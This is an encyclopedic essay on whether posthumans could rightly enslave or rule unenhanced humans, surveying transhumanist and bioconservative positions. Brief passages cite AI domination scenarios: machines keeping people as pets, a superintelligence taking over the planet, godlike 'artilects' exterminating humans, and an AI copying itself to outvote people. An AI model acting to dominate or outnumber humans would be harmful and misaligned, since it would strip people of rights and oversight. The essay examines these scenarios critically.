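# Whether Posthumans Would Have a Right to Enslave or Subordinate Unenhanced Humans

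## What the question asks

Posthumans would be beings with capacities far above those of any human alive today. None exist yet, but they might one day share a world with unenhanced humans. The question, which belongs to ethics and political philosophy, is whether posthumans would then have to respect those people's rights or could rightly own, use or rule them.

The question comes out of the debate over human enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. The same ankle surgery is therefore a treatment for an injured cyclist and an enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to extend their capacities with technology, possibly to the point of becoming posthuman. Bioconservatives oppose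 using technology to change human nature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) distinguishes the fear that being posthuman might itself be degrading from the fear that posthumans might threaten ordinary humans. The question about rights comes from the second fear, but even a complete answer to it would not settle how dangerous posthumans would be.

### Posthumans and their capacities

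The usual definition of a posthuman, from a document that Bostrom (2003) wrote up for the World Transhumanist Association, is a possible being whose "basic capacities so radically exceed those of present humans" that it is no longer clearly human by present standards. The movement's later online edition, the *Transhumanist FAQ*, traces the document to 1998 and credits a group of transhumanists, including Max More, Natasha Vita-More and James Hughes, so the definition does not rest on one author's authority. Bostrom adds that the word does not imply that humans have died out, and that becoming posthuman would take radical changes to brain and body, not merely a new view of oneself.

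Bostrom describes several ways in which posthumans could come about. A biological human might accumulate many small alterations that add up to a profound change. Someone might transfer a human mind to a computer (an "upload") and then enhance it. Engineers might also build a wholly synthetic artificial intelligence, which Bostrom counts as posthuman even though it was never human. Most writers on enhancement have biologically altered people in mind, so their arguments may not apply to other kinds of posthumans. An argument that relies on the posthumans' human parentage, for instance, does not apply to a synthetic AI.

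An unenhanced human is one whose capacities lie within the present human range, which includes both chess champions and people with severe cognitive disabilities.

Both definitions concern what a being can do, and neither settles how much it counts morally. *Weak transhumanism* gives the example of an enhancement that lets someone run at 100 miles an hour. The enhancement would be radical, but nobody would have serious grounds for thinking that the runner now deserved more moral consideration than other people. Greater intelligence is a harder case because many philosophers base moral rank on mental capacities, but the claim that more capable beings have a higher rank would still need an argument.

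### Moral standing, moral status and persons

Much of the vocabulary for that argument comes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan. Nicholas Agar (2012) adopts Buchanan's definitions in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, though he disputes Buchanan's conclusions. A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right. Moral status is comparative, so one of two beings with standing may count for more than the other. If a rabbit's pain matters for the rabbit's own sake, the rabbit has standing. If killing a human is a more serious wrong than killing the rabbit, other things being equal, the human may also have a higher status. Some philosophers treat the two terms as synonyms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*.

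Someone who can save either a human or a rabbit from death usually has a stronger reason to save the human, but according to the same encyclopedia entry, that alone does not prove a difference in status. The human may simply lose more by dying. This distinction matters for posthumans because they could have far more to lose than humans without having a higher status.

Philosophers who think that moral status comes in degrees call the top degree full moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its core is a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or causing it to suffer, even to benefit others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help the being and to treat it fairly. The presumption may give way in rare cases, perhaps when very many lives are at stake, but even then there is reason to regret what had to happen. The word "full" need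 not mean that no higher status is possible. The encyclopedia's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* uses the word but leaves that question open.

Philosophers most readily grant full moral status to persons. Agar sets out two accounts of what a person is. On the Kantian account, which Buchanan favours, a person can reason about what to do (practical reason), answer to others for its conduct, and hold them to account for theirs. On the Lockean account, a person is a rational, self-conscious being, aware that it has interests that persist over time. *The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs* gives a longer list of the usual capacities: autonomy, rationality, self-awareness, language, sociability, moral agency and intentional action.

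"Person" does not mean "member of the human species" on either account. Agar imagines a sheep cybernetically enhanced to have the mental powers of a human person. The sheep would then qualify for a person's protections. Conversely, theories that tie full status to sophisticated capacities have trouble explaining why infants and severely impaired humans should have it, as most people think they do. The central case for the present question is still fairly clear, because ordinary adult humans are persons on either account, and so is any posthuman that can reason about what to do, answer for its actions and look ahead to its own future. Buchanan uses "mere person" as a technical term, with no insult intended, for a person who has no status above personhood. It is disputed whether there could also be "post-persons", who do have such a status.

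### What a right to enslave would be

The phrase "a right to enslave" can mean several things, so people who argue over it may have different meanings in mind. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished the elements that make up most rights, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) illustrates each with an everyday case. A walker who finds a shell on the beach has a liberty to pick it up, which means only that she has no duty to leave it there. An employee has a claim to her wages, which means that her employer owes her a duty to pay them. A ship's captain has a power over a midshipman because she can give him a new duty by ordering him to scrub the deck.

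A posthuman with a liberty to enslave humans would have no duty to refrain. Claims and duties come in pairs, so if humans have a claim against being enslaved, posthumans have a duty not to enslave them and therefore no liberty to do so. Anyone who defends the liberty must hold that humans have no such claim and that enslaving them wrongs no one. Humans would still be free to resist. In the state of nature that Thomas Hobbes described, everyone has an unlimited liberty to defend themselves and nobody has a claim against attack. Posthumans and humans could stand in the same relation, so that humans would do no wrong by running away even though posthumans did no wrong by capturing them.

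If a posthuman had a claim to its slaves, others would have a duty not to prevent it from taking and keeping them. A neighbour who hid a runaway would wrong the owner. Other posthumans who disapproved of slavery would also have a duty not to interfere.

A power would go further, since it would enable a posthuman to turn a person into property. Ownership is a bundle of Hohfeld's elements. The owner of a computer has a liberty to use it, a claim that others leave it alone, and powers to lend, abandon or sell it. A power to enslave would be the ability to acquire such a bundle over a human being by some act, such as capture or purchase, and so to cancel claims that the human had until then. Someone who is not subject to a power has what Hohfeld called an immunity against it. If humans have a moral immunity against enslavement, then chaining them, selling them and working them to death would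 not change their rights, and each day of this treatment would violate those rights again.

Each of these elements can exist in law, in morality or in both, and the history of slavery shows how far law and morality can differ. In *Slavery Convention*, his introductory note to the treaties on the subject, the international lawyer Jean Allain recounts that Europeans long agreed that slavery was contrary to natural law but lawful under the *jus gentium*, the law of nations. A posthuman legislature could likewise give itself a legal power to own humans, but whether it had a moral right to do so would remain an open question.

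The standard legal definition of slavery comes from a treaty that states signed at Geneva in 1926. The amended text, the United Nations' *Slavery Convention* (1955), defines slavery as the "status or condition of a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Allain notes that the supplementary convention of 1956 and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court use substantially the same definition. Any one of these powers is enough, so a posthuman that put humans to work as its property but never sold one would still be a slaveholder. Because the treaty aimed, in Allain's account, to end slavery in law as well as in fact, the parties undertook both to free people and to remove the legal power to own them.

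### Slavery, sacrifice and guardianship

In this report, subordination includes slavery, sacrifice and guardianship. Each places one group under another's authority or use, and all three come up equally often in arguments about posthumans.

Slavery combines ownership with forced labour. The sugar plantations of the Americas are the best-known example. According to Allain, traders forcibly took 12.5 million people from Africa between 1501 and 1866 to produce commodities in the New World. People can also be forced to work without being owned, as military conscripts are. The Geneva treaty deals with forced labour in a separate article, which restricts it to public purposes, and a later convention made exceptions for conscription and prison labour.

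Sacrifice means harming some in order to benefit others. Agar takes an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which a reactor is about to destroy a town, and the only way to prevent it is to let a few of the plant's workers die. Posthumans might do something similar on a larger scale if they tested dangerous medicines on humans, as humans now test them on animals.

Guardianship is kindly rule without consent. A pet owner, for example, feeds the animal, takes it to the vet and decides where it may go. The artificial-intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky described this kind of rule when he remarked that machines might keep people as pets. Guardianship can also be political. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* starts from the fact that adults exclude children from voting and run institutions too complex for some cognitively disabled people to take part in. Beings capable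 of much more sophisticated cooperation might think themselves entitled to set up their own institutions, in which ordinary humans could play no effective part.

An argument for one of these arrangements need not support another. Parents may overrule a seven-year-old in many matters, which most philosophers consider compatible with the child's full moral status, but they may not sell her or kill her for her organs. If humans stood to posthumans as children stand to adults, that would support posthumans ruling humans in the humans' own interest, and would count against owning them. Similarly, those who accept the reactor case think the town may sacrifice workers who are everyone's moral equals, but none of them infers that the town owns the survivors. A defender of slavery could hold that masters may command their slaves' labour but may not kill them. The pet comparison can mislead because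 a pet is usually property as well as a ward, so someone who begins by defending the care may end up defending the ownership without having argued for it.

### What posthumans would do and what they may do

Whether posthumans would have a right to enslave humans is a moral question, separate from whether they would do so, which evidence about psychology, institutions and the balance of power can help answer. In 2002, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi warned that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as fit for "slavery or slaughter". This is a prediction, and if it came true, the posthumans might still be doing something monstrous. Allain observes that slavery has existed in most civilisations, but few people now think that helps justify it. Posthumans might also have a right to rule humans and no interest in using it. Predictions do matter in deciding whether to create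 posthumans and with what safeguards, and much of the quarrel between transhumanists and bioconservatives is about that decision.

Whether posthumans would have such a right depends partly on whether moral status stops rising at personhood. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that the capacities usually thought to confer status come in degrees, so anyone setting a threshold must justify how much of a capacity it requires as well as which capacity it uses. Those who draw the line at personhood must therefore explain why nothing beyond it makes a difference. If status does stop there, posthumans might still have much more at stake than humans, and philosophers disagree about whether larger interests may outweigh smaller ones when the smaller ones include a person's life or freedom. If status rises further, one must still show that higher status permits owning or sacrificing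 beings with less. Another question is whether justice binds beings much more powerful than humans, who have nothing to gain or fear from them. Guardianship raises the separate issue of whether good treatment can make up for the lack of consent. If humans do have rights against posthumans, someone must also be able to enforce them against a much stronger party.

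## The transhumanist answer

Mainstream transhumanists hold that posthumans would have no right to enslave anyone. On this view, rights belong to persons of any species, so posthumans who are persons would have them, and unenhanced people would keep all of theirs. Transhumanism's best-known opponents also condemn slavery. Bostrom has written that he and Annas, Andrews and Isasi, who predicted "slavery or slaughter", would all regard murder and enslavement as atrocities, whether committed by posthumans against humans or by humans against posthumans. The two sides disagree about whether creating posthumans would lead to such crimes, and about what human rights depend on.

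### Bostrom on posthuman dignity

Bostrom wrote his 2005 paper against bioconservatives who see posthumans as a threat to human dignity. He complains that people sometimes invoke human dignity in place of clear ideas, and he distinguishes two meanings of "dignity". One is moral status, in particular an inalienable right to a basic level of respect, and the other, taken from the Oxford English Dictionary, is excellence or worthiness. A swindler has dignity as moral status, so other people owe him basic respect, but he may have very little dignity as excellence.

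Bostrom argues that a posthuman could have both kinds. In his view, humans already vary widely in excellence, and posthumans could have it too, perhaps to a greater degree than the best humans. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, predicted that technical mastery over human nature would end in something like Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that the people in the novel are not posthumans, since their bodies and lifespans are ordinary and their rulers have deliberately stunted most people's minds. Huxley does depict subordination, but his ten world controllers achieve it by limiting other people's abilities.

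The distinction also means that being wiser and kinder than humans would not by itself give posthumans a right to rule them. Those traits would give posthumans more dignity as excellence, but rights depend on dignity as moral status. Among humans, nobody thinks that an admirable person may own a vicious one. An argument that infers greater dignity from posthumans' wisdom and kindness, and then greater rights from that dignity, uses the word in two different senses.

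Bostrom holds that a being's dignity depends on what it is and what it could become, not on its ancestry or how it came into existence. A laboratory origin would therefore not disqualify a posthuman from moral status. He adds that what people are depends on technology and society as well as on their DNA. Modern people read, fly, file tax returns and, by his figures, live about three times as long as people did in the Pleistocene. A hunter-gatherer might already think of them as posthuman. These changes have not deprived them of moral status, so Bostrom infers that further changes need not either.

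The hunter-gatherer comparison also bears on the status of people who remain unenhanced, although Bostrom does not use it for that purpose. An engineer in a modern city can do far more than a hunter-gatherer alive today, yet the two have the same rights, so a large gap in what people can do is compatible with equal status. However, the engineer's advantage comes almost entirely from tools and schooling. If the two had been swapped at birth, each could have led the other's life. Posthumans would by definition differ from humans in their basic capacities, and the comparison provides no example of such a gap.

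For unenhanced humans, the paper's most important question is whether they would lose status when posthumans gained it. Bostrom attributes this worry to the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who fears that new kinds of enhanced person would undermine the equal dignity on which liberal democracy depends. According to Bostrom, people who share this worry seem to assume that moral recognition has a fixed total, so that granting it to some takes it from others. He finds no evidence for such a "conservation law". Western societies once reserved full moral status for a few, but later extended it to men without property or noble birth, to women and to non-white people, and the number of people who had it grew. Bostrom thinks they could extend it again to posthumans, and perhaps to some higher primates and human-animal chimaeras, without taking it from anyone.

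This is a good reply to the idea of a fixed quantity, but anyone who thinks that status depends on a being's own capacities has a simpler reason to accept the reply's conclusion. A woman who can reason and answer for her conduct does not lose either capacity when the first posthuman comes into existence, so her status does not change.

The historical cases are less helpful on whether a new, higher rank could appear. The women and labourers who won recognition had the same capacities as the men who already had it, and they asked to be treated as equals, so admitting them did not create a class above society's existing members. Posthumans might claim such a rank, in which case humans would keep the status they had before but would no longer be at the top.

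Bostrom also considers the opposite fear, that enhanced people would be the ones subordinated. The philosopher Hans Jonas warned that genetic design would give the present generation power over defenceless descendants, a "future bondage of the living to the dead". Jürgen Habermas worried that people who knew someone had programmed their genes might no longer relate to others as equals. Bostrom answers Jonas that more advanced descendants could undo any change they disliked. He answers Habermas that a person whose parents chose her genes has as much choice over her life as one whose genes came by chance, and perhaps more if the changes widened her abilities. The equality Bostrom defends therefore protects designed people from their designers as well as ordinary humans from posthumans.

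### Hughes on personhood and "human-racism"

In *Humanism for personhood*, the sociologist James Hughes (2004) turns the same idea into a political programme. He starts from what he considers a basic humanist belief, that human life is valuable because of people's capacity for thought, feeling and conscience. He regards sex, race and genome as merely biological characteristics, so he thinks that making rights depend on having a human genome is the same mistake as making them depend on skin colour. He calls this "human-racism". His main targets are Annas and Andrews, who wrote that membership in the human species is central to the meaning and enforcement of human rights.

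Hughes adopts John Locke's account of a person as a rational, self-conscious being. A chimpanzee or a computer might meet this description, and some living human bodies do not. He concludes that societies should extend "human rights" and citizenship to all persons, "ape, human, posthuman, or machine", and build global institutions to protect them.

Citizenship would protect unenhanced humans from more than slavery. Hughes wants every person to be free from domination by other people, to have food, housing and education, and to control their own life. A well-fed human living as a posthuman's ward would still lack that control, so Hughes's position rules out kindly guardianship of competent adults as well as ownership. In his book *Citizen Cyborg*, also from 2004, he combines this position with social-democratic economics under the name "democratic transhumanism". Governments would check that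 enhancements were safe and make them available to everyone, and individuals would decide what to do with their own bodies.

In a later essay, *Beyond The Human Race*, Hughes questions whether there is a species boundary to defend. Humans share most of their genes with other species, so a defender of the human genome would have to identify the genes that matter. The genes for hairlessness and upright posture are unlikely candidates, since Hughes doubts that anyone would deny citizenship to a person born without those traits. The fossil and genetic record doesn't provide a clear boundary either, because humans and Neanderthals interbred. Hughes also doubts that modified people would see themselves as a separate species. People with pacemakers or vaccinations do not, and he compares talk of "posthumans" to a sixteenth-century peasant imagining the twentieth century as a struggle between monarchists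 and "post-monarchists". In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) similarly expects a continuum of modified people that overlaps with the unmodified.

A blurred boundary is weaker evidence than Hughes suggests. Children become adults gradually, but a two-year-old and a forty-year-old still differ in ways that affect their rights. If some people enhanced themselves much more than others, the least and most enhanced could also differ greatly. The lack of a boundary makes it hard to sort everyone into two castes by species, which Hughes opposes, but someone could still rank people by ability.

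His more important claim is that the posthumans people have in mind when they propose human enhancement could all communicate with humans and enter into moral relationships with them. If that is right, humans and posthumans could make agreements, give each other reasons and complain about broken promises, which is much of what treating someone as a fellow citizen requires. The claim seems plausible for a healthier, cleverer biological human. It is less certain for some of the posthumans Bostrom describes in the FAQ, who might abandon their bodies, share memories directly and have concerns that humans cannot fathom. He also suggests that the boundaries between their minds might be less sharp than those between human minds. A human could then have trouble working out which of them had made a promise.

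Equal citizenship for machines would create a further problem, even if everyone respected it. In a 2018 debate on robot rights that includes Cato Unbound's *Becoming Transhuman*, the economist David D. Friedman asks what would happen if a sentient artificial intelligence made ten thousand copies of itself and they all voted. Human voters would keep their rights and status but could still lose every election. This is consistent with Bostrom's point that moral recognition does not run out when newcomers share it, because each voter's share of political power, unlike moral recognition, shrinks as the number of voters grows.

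### What the Declaration and the FAQ promise

The movement also has two collective statements of its ethics. The shorter, *The Transhumanist Declaration*, has eight clauses. Twenty-two people, including Bostrom and Max More, drafted the original (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), and the board of Humanity+ adopted a revised text in 2009. The sixth clause calls for policy that respects autonomy and individual rights and shows concern for the "interests and dignity of all people around the globe". The seventh advocates the well-being of all sentience, including non-human animals and any future artificial intellects or modified life forms.

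Neither clause mentions slavery or equality. The seventh is wider in scope because it covers every being that can feel, but it concerns well-being and grants no rights. A slaveholder who kept his slaves healthy and content could claim to support it. The sixth would count against him, because owning people is incompatible with respecting their autonomy. But it is a general guide for policy, and it does not cover what should happen if the interests of "all people" conflict with the much larger interests of posthumans.

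Bostrom is more explicit in the FAQ, where he writes that transhumanists do not regard people as disposable and think it would be wrong to let existing people die unnecessarily in order to replace them with "better" ones. The aim is to give people the option of becoming posthuman. He measures improvement in the human condition by whether the lives of individual humans have improved, so even a flourishing posthuman civilisation would not count as an improvement for human neighbours it left worse off. He also denies that transhumanists consider themselves superior to other people, since believing that everyone should have the chance to grow beyond human limits does not involve claiming to be more advanced than anyone else.

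The FAQ also contains the clearest statement of a right not to enhance. Bostrom describes a world in which people may choose whether to be enhanced, and others respect their choice. He applies this even to life extension, which he regards as enormously valuable. If people turned down a longer life and chose to die, he would regret their decision but think that everyone had to respect it. Baily and colleagues only imply such a right. Their eighth clause favours wide personal choice, but its examples are all techniques that people might want to use, such as memory aids and life-extension therapies.

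People who refused enhancement might want to live apart. Bostrom suggests that the ideal society might allow voluntary communities to withdraw from the rest of the world and keep to traditional ways of life. He recognises that outsiders would have security concerns and that some people inside might need protection from their own community. He also says we have yet to work out how beings with vastly different capabilities could live together happily and peacefully. The right to refuse enhancement protects people from being changed, but those who use it might still need a good deal of help from others to live well.

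Many unenhanced people would never have refused enhancement. Some would be unable to afford it, and others would have had parents who refused it on their behalf. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, a later edition of the FAQ, says that new technologies may at first be affordable only for the rich, and it recommends progressive taxation and social security coverage for genetic enhancements. It leaves the decision about children to parents' consciences, but includes the argument that parents have a moral responsibility to use safe and effective methods. Bostrom goes further in his dignity paper, calling it irresponsible to expose a child to the risk of diminished basic capacities when a safe alternative exists.

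These cases matter because people sometimes defend unequal treatment by pointing to a choice the disadvantaged person made. A posthuman might tell a human that she could have had the same abilities but declined them. That would be a poor excuse for enslaving her, since declining a medical procedure gives nobody else a claim to her labour, and no excuse for enslaving her children, who did not make the choice.

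One passage in the FAQ fits awkwardly with equal rights for machines. Bostrom recommends that engineers make friendliness to humans the top goal of a superintelligence, because a single such mind might be able to take over the planet. But if the machine were a person, its makers would have created someone whose highest purpose was to be good to another group, which resembles service more than citizenship. In the 2005 paper he asks only for "humane inclinations", which parents also try to instill in their children.

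### Whether persons could still be outranked

The arguments of Bostrom and Hughes show that species membership cannot justify slavery. A posthuman who defended enslaving a human solely on the grounds that she belonged to *Homo sapiens* would be citing a biological difference without explaining why it mattered, just as a slaveholder does when he cites his captive's skin color. This objection holds even if posthumans turn out to be a separate species with a sharp boundary. It applies equally to a human who wanted to keep a posthuman as property on the grounds that human rights are for humans.

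A posthuman could try to justify enslaving a human without appealing to species, by claiming a greater capacity for thought, feeling and conscience. Hughes thinks these capacities are what make a life valuable, and unlike skin colour they come in degrees. Rejecting species as a basis for moral status therefore removes one reason for ranking humans below posthumans but leaves the one posthumans would be more likely to give.

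Hughes supports his case with the history of emancipation. As he tells it, opponents of equality claimed that women and Africans were biologically incapable of it, and humanists replied that they had the same capacities for thought and feeling as white men. Those opponents were wrong about the facts, but a posthuman who claimed greater capacities than a human would, by definition, be right. Unlike the abolitionists, Hughes therefore also needs the premise that once a being has enough of these capacities to be a person, having more of them makes no difference to its basic rights.

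Hughes seems to accept this premise. Locke's definition describes an ability to reason and to think of oneself as lasting over time, and it does not give higher status to those who reason better. Hughes also takes seriously the claim that great apes and cetaceans are roughly the moral equals of humans because their minds are complex, although few people would say that a chimpanzee can reason as well as a human adult. If humans can share citizenship with apes despite that difference, posthumans can share it with humans despite a similar one. This argument from consistency is appealing, but it will not persuade someone who denies apes equal rights. Hughes does not argue separately for a limit beyond which greater capacities stop mattering.

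Bostrom leaves the question open in the FAQ. He writes that what determines moral status is a matter of debate, and he lists factors that may combine to settle its degree, including personhood, sentience and the capacity for autonomous moral choice. He then claims that posthuman persons could have "at least the same level" of moral status as present humans. He uses the phrase to defend posthumans against people who would deny them any dignity, but taken literally, it also allows them a higher level than humans.

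Another factor on his list could be worse for humans. He mentions that belonging to the same community as the person making the judgement might perhaps count. If it did, posthumans who formed their own community could give humans a lower status as outsiders, and humans in the secluded settlements he recommends would be especially at risk. The common citizenship Hughes demands would prevent this by making everyone a member of one political community.

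Transhumanists may be able to rule out slavery without settling whether any beings have a higher moral status than persons. Bostrom defines dignity, in the sense of moral status, as an inalienable right to a *basic* level of respect. Everyone can be owed this minimum even if some beings are owed more. It is hard to see how owning a person could be compatible with even basic respect. Whether the minimum would also forbid sacrificing a few humans to save many posthumans depends on how much respect counts as basic, which his paper does not specify.

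### Humans who are not persons

A theory that protects persons must also account for humans who are not persons. Hughes gives two examples, fetuses and the brain-dead, who he says have no interests. He presents this as an advantage because it allows women to control their bodies, patients to benefit from stem-cell research and families to bury their dead.

Hughes does not discuss newborn babies or people with severe cognitive disabilities in this essay, and they are much harder cases. A newborn cannot think of itself as the same being at different times, so it is not yet a person on Locke's definition, and Hughes writes that only persons have interests. Taken strictly, this would imply that a baby has no interest in being free from pain. Very few people believe that, and it conflicts with other transhumanist texts. Bostrom insists in the FAQ that every being capable of feeling pain has some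 moral status, and Baily and colleagues include all sentience in the seventh clause of the Declaration.

That would give infants and severely disabled people some protection, although the FAQ also gives mice "some moral status". Relatives and neighbours, who are persons, would usually object if posthumans took these people away. But then the prohibition on enslaving them would depend on whether anyone objected, and an orphan with no friends would have less protection than a loved child with the same capacities.

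The idea that dignity depends partly on what a being could become would help explain why infants have it, since nearly all of them will be persons in a few years. But it would also apply to many fetuses, which Hughes excludes. Adults with permanent disabilities would have the potential for personhood only if posthumans or someone else could cure them. It would be strange if the wrongness of using someone as a tool depended on whether a treatment existed.

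In his 2005 paper, Bostrom suggests that societies should perhaps decide the status of fetuses, people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease and the brain-dead separately from the issue of posthumans. That is a reasonable way to limit a short paper, and humans who are not persons would need protection even if posthumans never existed. But the two issues are connected. Many people now protect every human being because he or she is human. Transhumanists ask them to stop relying on species so that posthumans can be included, and this change of principle puts some humans' full status in doubt. Bostrom's historical reply does not address that problem, because the earlier extensions of rights did not require anyone to give up the idea that all humans count.

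### Transhumanists who do not promise equality

Some writers in or near the movement offer unenhanced humans much less. The American transhumanist Zoltan Istvan is the mildest case. In Cato Unbound's *Becoming Transhuman*, he recalls delivering a Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the US Capitol during his presidential campaign. The bill covers humans, sentient artificial intelligences, cyborgs and "other advanced sapient life forms", and he hopes the United Nations will amend the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the same way. His view of who should have rights is close to Hughes's.

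Istvan is much less reassuring about people who stay as they are. He expects robots and genetically altered beings to become superior to humans within his daughters' lifetimes and to threaten people's livelihoods. Rich people and large corporations, he thinks, will probably own the technology. He advises people to merge with it, to insist that it benefit all humanity and to "go full cyborg". Humanity may have no choice but to upgrade itself, he writes, if it wants to survive and not be left behind.

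This is practical advice, and it gives posthumans no right over anyone. Istvan does not propose to force enhancement on people. But he departs from the Declaration's wide personal choice, because most people would not describe a choice between upgrading and being left behind that way. The unenhanced would have formal rights but might still be unable to support themselves.

Jethro Knights, the hero of Istvan's novel *The Transhumanist Wager*, goes much further. Istvan (2013), in *Death is Not Destiny*, introduces him as a man who will do anything to become immortal through science, even if that might mean sacrificing what most people would call humanity. *Book Review*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the think tank that Hughes directed, quotes Knights's first law of transhumanism: "a transhumanist must safeguard one's own existence above all else". According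 to a New York Times summary on the novel's page, Knights founds a floating city-state of technology billionaires and wages a holy war from it against a theocratic United States. The transhumanist writer Gennady Stolyarov, in *The Businessman as Radical Revolutionary*, describes the city-state as a base from which transhumanism can spread until the whole world adopts it.

The first law resembles the unlimited liberty of Hobbes's state of nature and does not amount to a right to own people. If enslaving others were the only way for Knights to stay alive, the law would require him to do it, and if his captives followed the same law, it would require them to escape or kill him. The law is incompatible with the Declaration's concern for the interests and dignity of all people, because a follower could respect other people's rights only when doing so did not endanger his own life.

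Knights's beliefs are not necessarily Istvan's. Istvan has conceded that Knights arguably goes too far in some ways, and has said that he wrote the book largely to start a public discussion about life extension. Other transhumanists have criticised the book as anti-egalitarian and totalitarian. The transhumanist Giulio Prisco, whom IEET quotes, calls Knights's philosophy an "extreme, militant version" of libertarian transhumanism, which suggests that he sees it as a distortion of a view some transhumanists hold.

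The computer scientist Hugo de Garis writes about a far greater gap in power. He discussed the moral dilemmas of ultra-intelligent machines in a 1989 paper, published as *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990). An "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is a godlike machine, and in *The Artilect War* he imagines mental capacities "trillions of trillions of times above the human level". He predicts that humanity will split over whether to build artilects. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he calls the supporters "Cosmists" and the opponents "Terrans". Cosmists would pursue the project almost as a religion and see it as creating the next dominant species. Terrans would fear that artilects might one day come to see humans as inferior pests and exterminate them.

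De Garis expects the two sides to fight a war in the second half of this century, which he thinks may kill billions of people, according to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*. The Terrans would also fight "Cyborgists", who want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their bodies.

These are predictions, and the ladder of dominant species describes only who would have the most power. Being at the top would not entitle a species to do as it likes with the others, any more than humans are entitled to do as they like with dogs. The Cosmist position already conflicts with the Declaration over existential risk. Baily and colleagues make reducing that risk an urgent priority, whereas a Cosmist would accept some risk of human extinction for the sake of something greater. The Terrans would bear that risk too, although they had refused it.

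The movement's debt to Friedrich Nietzsche raises a related suspicion. Nietzsche's Zarathustra teaches that man is something to be overcome and looks forward to a higher type, the overman. This ideal concerned exceptional individuals, who would have to free themselves from what Nietzsche called the slave morality of Christianity. Someone who applied it to posthumans might expect them to have little patience with equal rights. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Fukuyama warns against giving up the idea of a special human dignity, and considers Nietzsche a much better guide to the consequences of doing so than the many bioethicists and "casual academic Darwinians" who offer moral advice today.

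Transhumanists disagree about how much they owe Nietzsche. Bostrom considers transhumanism's resemblance to Nietzsche's thought superficial. He argues that Nietzsche wanted personal growth and cultural refinement and had no interest in technological transformation, and that transhumanism has at least as much in common with John Stuart Mill, who cared about individual liberty and the welfare of everyone. But Max More and the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner have both drawn heavily on Nietzsche in their versions of transhumanism.

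Such a debt does not by itself commit anyone to Nietzsche's views on equality. A person can share his hope of surpassing present humanity without his contempt for ordinary people, as More appears to have done. More's version of transhumanism, extropianism, came to include the principle of an "open society" that opposes authoritarian social control, and he was one of the twenty-two people who drafted the original Declaration.

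## The bioconservative answer

Bioconservatives hold that nobody should create posthumans, so the question should never arise. In their view, people owe one another equal rights because they share a human nature, and beings with a different nature would endanger that equality. Annas, Andrews and Isasi, specialists in health law, made this case in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002) and proposed an international treaty. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made it through political theory in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002).

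None of these authors says that posthumans would have a right to enslave humans. Annas and colleagues fear genocide and slavery, and regard both as crimes. They and Fukuyama claim that the reason for believing in equal rights would no longer be true, or that people would stop acting on that belief.

Fukuyama comes closer than the others to saying that rights themselves would change. *Transhumanism* (2004) asks what rights enhanced creatures would claim, and what rights they would possess compared with the people left behind. He does not answer, but he gives no support to a right to rule. In a later interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he criticised technology billionaires who, as he sees it, think cleverer people have an intrinsic right to rule others. Even if posthumans had more rights than unenhanced humans, those humans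 might still have a right not to be anyone's property.

### Why equality might need a shared nature

People are unequal in almost every measurable trait, including strength, intelligence and self-control. If rights depended on any of these, they would be unequal too. Equal rights seem to need a basis that everyone shares equally, and being human is one. A surgeon is no more human than her newborn baby or her patient with dementia. Nobody has to pass a test to qualify, so officials who want to deny someone's rights can't easily claim that he failed one.

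In his 2004 essay for a *Foreign Policy* feature on the world's most dangerous ideas, Fukuyama describes this as a red line that advanced societies have drawn around the human being. He notes that the American Declaration of Independence left out women and black people, and argues that the country's most serious political fights have been over who counts as fully human. Bostrom uses much the same history to show that the circle of recognition can keep growing. On Fukuyama's reading, the excluded people were always inside the line and society corrected a mistake about them, so those corrections set no precedent for admitting posthumans.

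Annas and colleagues find the same idea in human-rights law, which they trace to the recognition after the Second World War that all humans are fundamentally the same. They quote Daniel Lev of Human Rights Watch/Asia, who said in 1993 that people belong to one species and feel pain, hunger and other deprivations in exactly the same ways. He thought this was why people nowhere routinely accept that the powerful ought to be able to kill or torture others. A human jailer knows roughly what hunger and pain are like for his prisoner because he has the same kind of body, but a posthuman that could switch off its own pain might not.

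Fukuyama also argues that political equality depends on an empirical truth, the natural equality of human beings. He draws this from Thomas Jefferson, who wrote near the end of his life that most people had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few "booted and spurred" to ride them. Fukuyama asks what would happen to political rights if biotechnology could breed some people with saddles and others with boots and spurs.

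He told Walker that he thinks few people would deliberately engineer a servile race, but that elites might separate themselves genetically, as they already do by education and status. He cites the Middle Ages, when bad nutrition left the poor shorter and, he says, less mentally developed than aristocrats, and the visible difference reinforced the belief that the classes needed different political standing. He expects a biological difference produced by technology to lead to similar calls for different classes of rights. *All Too Human*, a review of his book from In These Times, describes a related fear that the lower class, pacified by drugs, might come to accept subordination as the natural consequence of inferior DNA.

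### Factor X

Fukuyama calls what all humans share "Factor X", the essential quality that entitles a person to a certain level of respect. In the main passages, quoted in *Saving Humanity?* (Smith, 2005), he describes it as moral choice, reason, language, sociability, sentience, emotions and consciousness "coming together in a human whole", and says it cannot be reduced to any one of them.

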